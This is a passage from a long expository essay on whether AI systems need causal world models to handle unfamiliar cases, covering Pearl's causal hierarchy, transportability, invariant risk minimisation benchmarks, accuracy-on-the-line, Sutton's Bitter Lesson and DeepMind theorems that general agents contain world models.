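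Knowing the answers at one level is generally not enough to answer questions at the next. Suppose half of a vehicle fleet's records show wipers on and a long stopping distance, and the other half show wipers off and a short one. At least two causal models fit these records exactly.

| | Rain causes both | Wipers lengthen the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Records with wipers on and a long stop | 50% | 50% |
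| Records with wipers off and a short stop | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a long stop if someone switches the wipers on regardless of the weather | 50% | 100% |

One test with the wipers running on a dry road would rule out the model in the right-hand column, while a billion more records of the same fleet would rule out neither model. This matters for unfamiliar cases because an intervention changes the distribution. If the manufacturer makes the wipers start automatically on dusty days, a car that treats moving wipers as a sign of a slippery road will brake too early in the dust.

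Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers all structural causal models, which are sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random influences. *Doing* collapses to *seeing* for a given model if every other model that produces the same observations also gives the same effects for every intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem as saying that the models for which a higher level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, in the same sense that a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reports that, without further assumptions, doing never collapses to seeing.

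The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a very short description is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data don't close this gap. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in real systems.

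It is easy to read too much into the theorem. It concerns all effects at once and a learner that assumes nothing, and a modest assumption is often enough to recover a particular effect. Say the fleet also records the weather $z$, and some drivers forget their wipers in the rain or leave them on afterwards. If the engineers assume that weather is the only common cause of wiper use and long stops, they can compare cars with and without wipers in the same weather and then average over the weather:

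$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

All the quantities on the right come from passive records. The assumption does not, and the records cannot confirm it.

The theorem also covers only passive observation. It applies to a LeCun-style system while the system watches video, but once the system starts acting, its data include interventions. Other proofs show that an agent able to cope with enough different changes must have learned a causal model. So Pearl's result shows that the model's causal content has to come from somewhere other than passive observation, but not that people have to write the model down.

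### Changing one part and keeping the rest

A structural causal model is attractive in practice because its equations are meant to be separate. One equation describes how the wipers respond to rain, and another describes how stopping distance depends on speed and grip. If a manufacturer changes the wiper software, only the wiper equation has to be replaced. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) cites work that treats shifts between domains as changes to a few mechanisms among many. If that is right, a system that has the equations needs new data only about the parts that changed. A network trained to predict stopping distance from all the variables at once may have to relearn much more, because the change affects correlations throughout its data.

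Pearl and Elias Bareinboim used this idea to work out when a result from one population carries over to another, a problem they call transportability. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.8 among young patients and by 0.4 among old ones. Researchers test it in a city where 75 percent of patients are young, and find an average effect of

$$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

In a second city only 25 percent of patients are young. The researchers don't need to repeat the experiment there, because they can keep the effect within each age group and change the weights:

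$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5.$$

Written generally, with $P^*$ for the new population and $z$ for the age group, the transport formula for this case is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the experiment and the second from a count of patients in the new city. Using the figure of 0.7 unchanged in the new city would overestimate the drug's effect there by 40 percent.

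The formula holds only if age is the only difference between the cities that alters the drug's effect. If young patients in the second city respond at 0.4 because of their diet, the true average there is 0.4, but the calculation still gives 0.5. The formula also needs experimental results for every age group, so transport helps when the same groups appear in different proportions but can't estimate the drug's effect on a new kind of patient.

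*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data causal knowledge can save in linear prediction. Its example is a program that predicts skin cancer from the disease's causes and symptoms. When the program moves to a population with different skin tones, one group of symptoms changes, while another may or may not. That leaves two candidate predictors, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the possibly stable symptoms. A small number of diagnosed patients from the new population can show which works better.

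In favourable conditions, causal knowledge reduces the number of new patients required from the order of $d/\varepsilon$ to the order of $d$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable excess error. For ten features and an excess error of 0.01, a learner with causal knowledge would need roughly ten patients and one without it about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. This reduction requires plenty of data from the old population and candidates that clearly differ in how well they work in the new one. If their errors differ by less than roughly $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of new patients, no algorithm can distinguish them reliably enough to benefit. Kostin and colleagues show that large shifts produce large differences, so causal knowledge reduces the number of patients most when the new population is very unlike the old.

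### Plain training on the benchmarks

The position has had a poor record on standard tests. The best-known attempt to get its benefits without a hand-drawn diagram is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019. It takes data from several domains, such as several hospitals, and looks for a representation $\phi$ of the input for which one and the same predictor $w$ is best in every domain $e$:

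$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its training method, IRM, on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours that a network must classify as low or high. Shape gives the right answer 75 percent of the time, because the designers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images. Colour agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in one training domain, 80 percent in another and only 10 percent in the test domain. Plain training minimises the average error over the pooled data, so it relies on colour and fails in the test domain. IRM should reject colour, because the best way of using it differs between the two training domains, and keep shape, which is equally reliable in both.

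Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with IRM and seven other special methods on DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets. They held back one domain of each dataset at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks. On average, plain training classified 67.0 percent of images from the held-back domains correctly, IRM 66.0 percent, and the best of the nine methods 67.2 percent. Both researchers had helped invent IRM, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the result.

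Even on Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8 percent and plain training 52.0, averaged over the choice of test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data from the test domain, IRM reached 70.2 percent and plain training 58.5. They don't consider this a fair test, since the test domain is supposed to be unknown. But the result suggests that IRM can find the invariant feature, and that nothing in the training domains favours the settings that make it do so, because colour helps predict the label there. They conclude that each method relies on its own untestable assumption about what stays the same across domains.

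The networks in DomainBed are long obsolete, but later work has found the same pattern. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested causal knowledge more directly, on 16 tasks using tables of data about people's health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to decide which features cause the outcome. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained some models on all the features and others on the causes alone, and tested them in new domains, such as a different racial group.

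In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error. In all five tasks where some features were effects of the outcome, using those features alongside its causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four other causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on a broad list of possible causes.

Nastl and Hardt say that none of this contradicts the theory, whose guarantee is narrower than people tend to assume. If the features include all the direct causes of the outcome, and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, the causal predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error when everything else may change without limit. Under a mild change, a predictor that also uses symptoms and other correlates can be much better. Leaving those out often made predictions much worse. Two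 tasks used intensive-care records with 7,491 features, only five of which counted as definite causes. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causes-only models did little more than predict the most common answer.

### Whether the tests contain the right shifts

Defenders of causal methods reply that these tests lack the kinds of shift the methods were designed for. On many benchmarks, the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data also have the highest accuracy on unfamiliar data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the models were relying on cues that reverse in the new domain, those that exploited the cues best on familiar data should do worst on unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a shift would expose reliance on a bad cue, and found that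 most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line. They argue that plain training wins on those benchmarks because the tests don't penalise reliance on such cues.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. The model would do well on more X-rays from the same archive but could miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most. A causal diagram with an arrow from diagnosis to tube is enough to predict this failure and to show that X-rays from before treatment are needed.

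This reply risks being circular, because if researchers accept only benchmarks on which plain training does badly, plain training will do badly on all of them. The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's data were real differences between real groups of people, and perhaps most shifts in practice are like that. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) weaken this defence in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They found groups of examples with similar meanings, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search for failures will tend to find some, so the size of a group doesn't show how often users would encounter it, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as accidents.

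Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, respond to Nastl and Hardt using the same data. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled as causes were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. For many of the non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or some unrecorded factor influenced both the features and the outcome, and in both cases the theory's conditions did not hold.

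They add a small artificial experiment in which the outcome is $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ stands for the other features. In training $s = 1$, and in the test it may switch to $-1$. The simplest version has one feature of each type, both coefficients equal to 1, and independent features and noise with variance 1. A model that learned to use both features then has an expected squared error of $(1-s)^2 + 1$, and a model that uses only $x$ has $s^2 + 1$. With no shift the errors are 1 and 2, so using both features is better. At $s = -1$ they are 5 and 2. The errors are equal at $s = \tfrac12$, so the causal model is better only once the other relationship has lost more than half its strength. However, if the formula is read as a causal equation, $\mathbf{r}$ is also a cause of $y$. The experiment therefore shows the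 value of features whose relation to the outcome is *stable*. Being a cause is one reason to expect stability, but it doesn't guarantee it.

This reply explains the benchmark results well, but it makes the position harder to apply. If Machlanski and colleagues are right, the causes Nastl and Hardt chose were not stable, even though they had consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner. Nastl and Hardt's experiments also tested only one use of causal knowledge, choosing which columns in a table to keep, and didn't test anything like the braking formula.

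### What the model has to contain

To replace missing experience, a causal model needs the right variables, the right structure and some data to fit it. Physics provides the variables for stopping a car, but a camera supplies pixels, not a measurement of grip. The level of detail also matters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that simple, uniform world models make planning intractable, and asked readers to imagine planning a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. He said people use many models at different levels of abstraction. He also said that AI has used world models since the 1950s, so there has been plenty of time to test the idea. It has worked mainly in areas where somebody had already chosen the variables, partly because choosing them is difficult.

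The causal structure is no easier to get from data. Even under favourable assumptions, algorithms that look for causes in observational data usually leave several causal diagrams that fit equally well. When Nastl and Hardt ran one of the classic algorithms on 14 of their tasks, it listed any causes in only four. For one of these, unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an effect. Kostin and colleagues give this difficulty as one of two reasons why invariance methods so often perform worse than plain training. The other is that even the correct invariant features may predict poorly in the setting where they are needed.

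Finally, both formulas still need some data. The braking formula needs at least one test on each surface, and the transport formula needs an experiment that includes both young and old patients. That is little data compared with recording every combination, and where people already understand the mechanism, this is the strongest argument that a model of causes can replace missing experience. Where they don't understand it, they usually need experience to discover it. For example, engineers know to include the water film because many cars had already skidded on wet roads.

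## The case that enough varied data will do

A system could also learn about wet roads directly from records of skidding cars, without anyone writing an equation for the water film. People who favour this route agree that a system has to predict what will happen, but they think nobody needs to design the part that makes the predictions, as long as the data are plentiful and varied enough.

### The Bitter Lesson

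The best-known text for this view is still Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the essay Marcus was answering in 2020. Sutton saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and it helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a more general method overtakes theirs because computation keeps getting cheaper.

The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering the world's structure, because that structure is endlessly complex.

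This history shows that hand-built structure has often lost to search and learning, but it is weaker evidence about world models than it seems. The chess and Go programs searched with the exact rules of the game, which are a hand-written world model. The hand-built structure that lost was human advice about which positions are good. Sutton makes a similar distinction in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He says that planning works in games because "we know the model", and that learning a model and then planning with it is still the big challenge.

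Nor does he think language models vindicate the essay. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), suggested that they must have built a world model in order to imitate so much text, Sutton replied that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He wants an agent that acts, sees the consequences and learns from them. In the 2026 interview he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They made enormous use of computation, but they depend on human text, and the internet is finite. He also rejected synthetic data as "a big mistake", since any simulator is tiny compared with the world. (Sutton has a stake in this. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.)

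Sutton accepts part of Marcus's complaint. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers tinkered until it did. As a remedy, he proposes that systems keep learning after release, which would shorten but not remove the delay before they know about something new.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give better evidence for optimism in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. In the table, an $R^2$ of 1 would mean that every point lay on the line.

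| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes | New photographs, collected in the same way | 0.995 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | The test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Small photographs in ten classes | The test photographs with random pixel noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
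| Wildlife photographs from fixed cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without |
| Tissue samples from several hospitals | Another hospital | No clear line |

The line appears once both axes are stretched by $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. Miller and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which two classes of cases scatter around two opposite centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$, multiplies the scatter by $\gamma$ and also moves the centres in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a given classifier relies on, so that last change hardly matters. What remains is

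$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on ordinary data}).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 10 percent error on ordinary data has about 18.5 percent error on shifted data. At 1 percent ordinary error the shifted error is 5.2 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 1.5 percent. Progress on ordinary data carries over to shifted data, but reducing the ordinary error a hundredfold reduces the shifted error only twelvefold.

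The derivation holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier learned. A shift that reverses a cue the model relies on, like colour in Colored MNIST, breaks that condition. Some models also generalised badly on the tissue samples, where accuracy was 95 percent at the familiar hospitals but ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent at the new one.

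Later work found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that did better on ordinary cases did worse on shifted ones. They warn that researchers who pick models by ordinary accuracy will never notice this pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features are enough to produce it. A model can use irrelevant features to fit a wrong label, and it then loses accuracy when those features change. Salaudeen and colleagues found test sets on which the line holds overall but fails for large groups of examples.

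Comparing networks' answers can help check whether their accuracy on ordinary data predicts their accuracy on shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. On the eight datasets it examined, agreement on shifted data was linearly related to agreement on ordinary data when, and only when, the same was true of accuracy.

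### What variety adds

Miller and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, from 1 to 80 percent of the full set. More data of the same kind moved the models up the line but never off it. Pretraining on other images sometimes moved them off it. For the wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet, a large and diverse set of photographs, followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs. For the satellite images, pretraining improved accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues suspect that the networks learned from ImageNet to handle different camera angles, which would help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellites that always point straight down.

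Adding varied data can remove a misleading correlation that more data of the same kind would preserve. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in one domain and 10 percent in another. With a million more images from the first domain, colour would still predict the label better than shape in the training data. Pooling equal numbers of images from the two domains brings colour's agreement with the label to 50 percent, so colour is no longer useful and plain training does better by using shape. The amount of data also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on one version of these digits, plain training trailed a network that saw only grey images by 13 percentage points with 500 training images and by 3 with 2,000.

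A network can also learn to handle a rare case from more common ones. Suppose one trip in a thousand includes a large object lying in the lane, one in a thousand includes thick fog, and the two are independent. They occur together once in a million trips. After 100,000 trips, there is a 90 percent chance that no recording shows both together, but about 100 recordings show each one. A network that has learned to stop for large objects and to slow down in fog may need no further training to handle the combination. Mobileye's model of slow learning leaves out this transfer from common cases to rare ones, but the transfer doesn't help when the parts interact, as a police officer and a red light do.

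Very broad pretraining is the extreme case of both ideas. A test that is out of distribution for a specialised network may be ordinary for one trained on a large part of the internet. It is often impossible to tell whether such a network is generalising or remembering, and Sutton complains that language models are a poor way to do science for this reason. A user may not care which it is doing. But broad pretraining had not removed reliance on misleading cues by the middle of 2025, when *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large models that handle both images and text on questions built around such cues. The best model answered 37.9 percent of the questions correctly. Those models are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the problem remains.

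### Whether networks only interpolate

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between training cases. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took this in its usual geometric sense. Treat each training case as a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are its features. The convex hull of the data is the set of all weighted averages

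$$\sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{with}\quad w_i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

With one feature, the hull is the range from the smallest value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting a new case is interpolation if the case lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

A new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data if some weighted sum of its features is higher than the same sum for every training case. With thousands of features, so many sums are possible that almost every new case exceeds all the training cases on at least one. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, new points start to fall inside the hull only when there are roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. At $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

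Most test photographs also lie outside the hull of the training photographs when both are represented by enough of a network's internal features. Balestriero and colleagues picked features at random from the 512 internal features of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90 percent of the test photographs lay inside the hull. With 20 features, 26 percent did, and with 30, only 1 percent did. Since such networks classify new photographs well, they can't only be interpolating in this sense.

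This doesn't prove that networks cope with unfamiliar cases, because the test photographs lay outside the hull even though they were similar to the training photographs. On a circle, for example, a new point between two neighbouring training points is outside the hull of the data, although it has close neighbours on both sides. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the internal activity of small image networks to four or eight numbers with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that most test images then lay inside the hull. But whether an image lay inside the hull was a poor guide to accuracy. Closeness to training images was a better guide, especially in the better networks.

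Critics can therefore restate their charge as a claim that networks do well near their training cases, with nearness measured in the features they have learned. Supporters of data can accept that, because good features place an overturned trailer close to other large obstacles. The convex hull of the training data doesn't help either side much with a car approaching at 200 km/h, because the car's speed, the one feature that matters, is outside the training range.

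### People fail too

Marcus used to publish lists of absurd answers from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, as evidence that they had no model of the world. Before GPT-4 came out, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that he could not see how the failures of two systems much smaller than the brain proved that a larger one would also fail. GPT-2 had about one billion adjustable values and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and GPT-3 made fewer mistakes. The brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate that Alexander calls irresponsible.

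He then questioned whether people have the faculty that Marcus found missing. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He also cited the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and added, "I do not talk of what I have not seen." Alexander suggests that people start with pattern-matching and that, with enough brainpower and the right culture, its deepest layers come to work like a world model. He gave this idea close to a 50-50 chance of being right.

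The first half of the reply is sound, but it shows only that Marcus's lists did not settle the matter. The evidence about people is weaker, because one child is a small sample and Luria's peasant may have been cautious rather than unable to reason. Alexander also gave a 66 percent chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. Language models have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When Patel pointed this out to Sutton, Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas the physical world "has to be learned".

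The comparison with people also raises a difficulty for the view that enough varied data will do. Transformer notes that Florida requires 50 hours of supervised driving before granting a licence, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles and still makes inexplicable mistakes.

### A tolerable failure rate

No application requires a system to be right every time. Suppose one case in a thousand is of an unfamiliar kind and a system fails on a fifth of those. This adds 0.02 percentage points to its failure rate, which hardly anyone would notice in a program that recommends films. In driving, the standard is the rate of deaths with human drivers, which leaves much less room for such failures.

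Whether a failure rate is tolerable then depends on which cases fail. Suppose 2 percent of tumours are of a rare, aggressive type. A program that finds 99 percent of the others and none of these still finds 97 percent of all tumours. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of cancer to show how a high average can hide consistent failure on a small group, and notes that industry leaderboards rarely report results by group. A tolerable rate has to be set for the cases that matter most, which are often the rare ones, where evidence takes longest to collect.

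### Who is building this way

In self-driving, Musk's call for 10 billion miles is the clearest example of relying on data. Waymo adds billions of simulated miles to its real ones, and since a simulator is a world model, Waymo relies on both data and a world model.

Developers keep scaling language models because it keeps working, according to *Transformer*, but several people behind earlier successes now want a different kind of data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Scale AI has adopted the phrase "era of experience" and sees opportunities in the change, though it has a commercial interest because it sells human-made training data to AI developers.

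Javed's example from robotics is a drone that navigates by echolocation. To train it on synthetic data, a company would first have to hire experts to work out how echoes behave and write a simulator. Oak Lab would rather have the drone learn from its own flights. Javed still wants agents to have a model, however. He thinks they should practise in simulators, "but simulators they make themselves".

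## The case that any system that generalises already contains a world model

Javed hopes that agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) will make their own simulators. Some researchers argue that any agent able to cope with enough unfamiliar situations must already have done so, and therefore contains a world model whether or not its designers intended it to. If they are right, "data or a world model" is a false choice, because the system learns its model from the data.

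The argument goes back to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved only that there is a best regulator that always responds to the same state in the same way, which is much less than the title suggests. A rule that gives the same response to every state meets that condition, so a thermostat that never switches on would count as a model of a house that never gets cold. Two recent proofs by researchers at Google DeepMind come much closer to justifying the title.

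### One decision under every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and then receives a score. The score depends on the decision and on the state of the world, which consists of variables that influence one another. The decision must not affect the score by changing the state of the world. Labelling an X-ray meets this condition, since the label doesn't change the patient's lungs, but steering a car violates it.

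Richens and Everitt model each distribution shift as a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$ regardless of the other variables. Examples include forcing a car's wipers on and reversing them so that they run exactly when they otherwise wouldn't. A shift can also apply one of several such changes at random. These shifts can produce recombined cases and changed mechanisms, but cannot add a variable that the description of the world lacked.

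The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it. Giving the agent this information makes the conclusion stronger, even though such help may seem unrealistic. An agent that copes without the information could also cope with it, by ignoring it, so any knowledge the agent needs when it has the information is also necessary when it doesn't.

Suppose the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift. Richens and Everitt prove that its policy, the rule by which it makes its decisions, then determines an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. For each variable $v_i$ with direct causes $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the recovered probabilities $P'$ satisfy

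$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. A perfect agent therefore yields the exact model, including variables that it never observes. With an imperfect agent, some weak causal links may go undetected. The theorem also requires that no single decision be best under every shift, since an agent could then make that decision every time and know nothing.

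Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can compute a good policy for every shift, and for any other goal that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The paper's main example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received a treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Any medical AI that matched the doctor would need the same knowledge. A memorised rule might be enough for one treatment, but the theorem applies only because the doctor has to cope with every possible change to every relevant variable.

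### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small numerical example that carries over to a car choosing between a normal and a slippery-road setting. The car scores 1 if the setting matches the road and 0 otherwise. In dry weather the road has good grip with probability 0.7, but an outside observer doesn't know this number and can see only which setting the car chooses.

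The observer announces a mixed shift. With probability $q$ the weather will be dry, and otherwise somebody will ice the road. The road then has good grip with probability $0.7q$. A perfect car chooses the normal setting as long as this exceeds one half, so it switches at

$$0.7\,q = 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

The observer tries many values of $q$, finds that the car switches at $q = 5/7$, and divides 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7. For rainy weather, the observer mixes rain with a treatment that guarantees good grip. The car now switches at $q = 5/9$, so the road is slippery in the rain with probability $0.5 \div 5/9 = 0.9$. Since grip changes when the observer changes the weather and nothing else, weather must be a cause of grip.

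Once the observer knows how weather affects grip, they can work backwards and use the same procedure to find how the season affects the weather, again with only one unknown at a time. At each step, the observer hides the agent's other inputs and holds fixed every variable that is not on the path to the score. The LessWrong post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* explains these steps in detail.

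An imperfect car's switching point is less exact. If the car may lose up to 0.05 points on average, it can choose either setting while $q$ is between about 0.68 and 0.75, so the observer can only place the probability between 0.67 and 0.74. According to the same post, the proof for imperfect agents also relies on three assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. The agent must never choose at random, its regret must be small in every situation and not just on average, and its switching points must be shifted versions of the perfect agent's. These might follow from the stated assumptions, according to the post. If they don't, the result for imperfect agents is somewhat narrower than it looks.

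### Many goals in one world

Cars and robots change the world by acting in it, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover most of what they do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that act repeatedly. They are arguing against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who claimed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

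In this version the world stays the same and the goals vary. The world has a finite number of states, and an action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent sees the complete state and must be able to reach any state from any other. The last condition rules out irreversible events, such as a crash that destroys the car.

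A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.2$, it must succeed at least 40 percent of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50 percent of the time.

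The proof again looks for a switch. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes opens and then swings shut. An observer offers it a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in 20 pushes, or press a green button and then have it open more than $k$ times. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, a perfect robot presses green for every $k$ up to 13 and red from 14 onwards. The observer concludes that the door opens with probability of about 14/20. Write $p$ for the true probability of such an event and $\hat p$ for the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues show that

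$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The right-hand side equals the standard error of an estimate from $(n-1)(1-\delta)/2$ independent trials. For $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.2$ that is 20 trials, so an estimate from the agent's choices is guaranteed to be about as accurate as one from watching the door 20 times.

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The same guarantee holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth 401.

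### Rare events and immediate goals

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. The table uses $\delta = 0.2$.

| True probability | Largest error at $n = 51$ | Largest error at $n = 5{,}001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

At depth 51, the bound allows an error of 0.007 for an event with probability 0.001, seven times the probability itself, so a model that assigned the event zero probability would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon or a positive failure rate $\delta$ need not learn such events. For the bound to equal the event's probability $p$, the depth $n$ must be about $2/(p(1-\delta))$, or roughly 2,500 for this event and 2.5 million for an event with probability one in a million.

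An agent may have learned more than the bound guarantees, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. A driving system could therefore perform well enough to meet the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about what happens on a flooded road. Like the guarantee for ordinary learning from examples, the theorem provides little assurance about rare cases.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. Richens and colleagues construct a short-sighted agent that makes the best choice whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nobody could work out that value from its behaviour. The agent in the 2024 theorem also makes only one decision, but unlike the short-sighted agent, it has to adapt to changes in the world.

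They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, although the test world was tiny.

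The model this method recovers gives the probability of each next state after each action, but it isn't a full causal model. When two variables change at the same moment, these probabilities generally don't show which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The 2025 theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover changed mechanisms such as a new traffic law.

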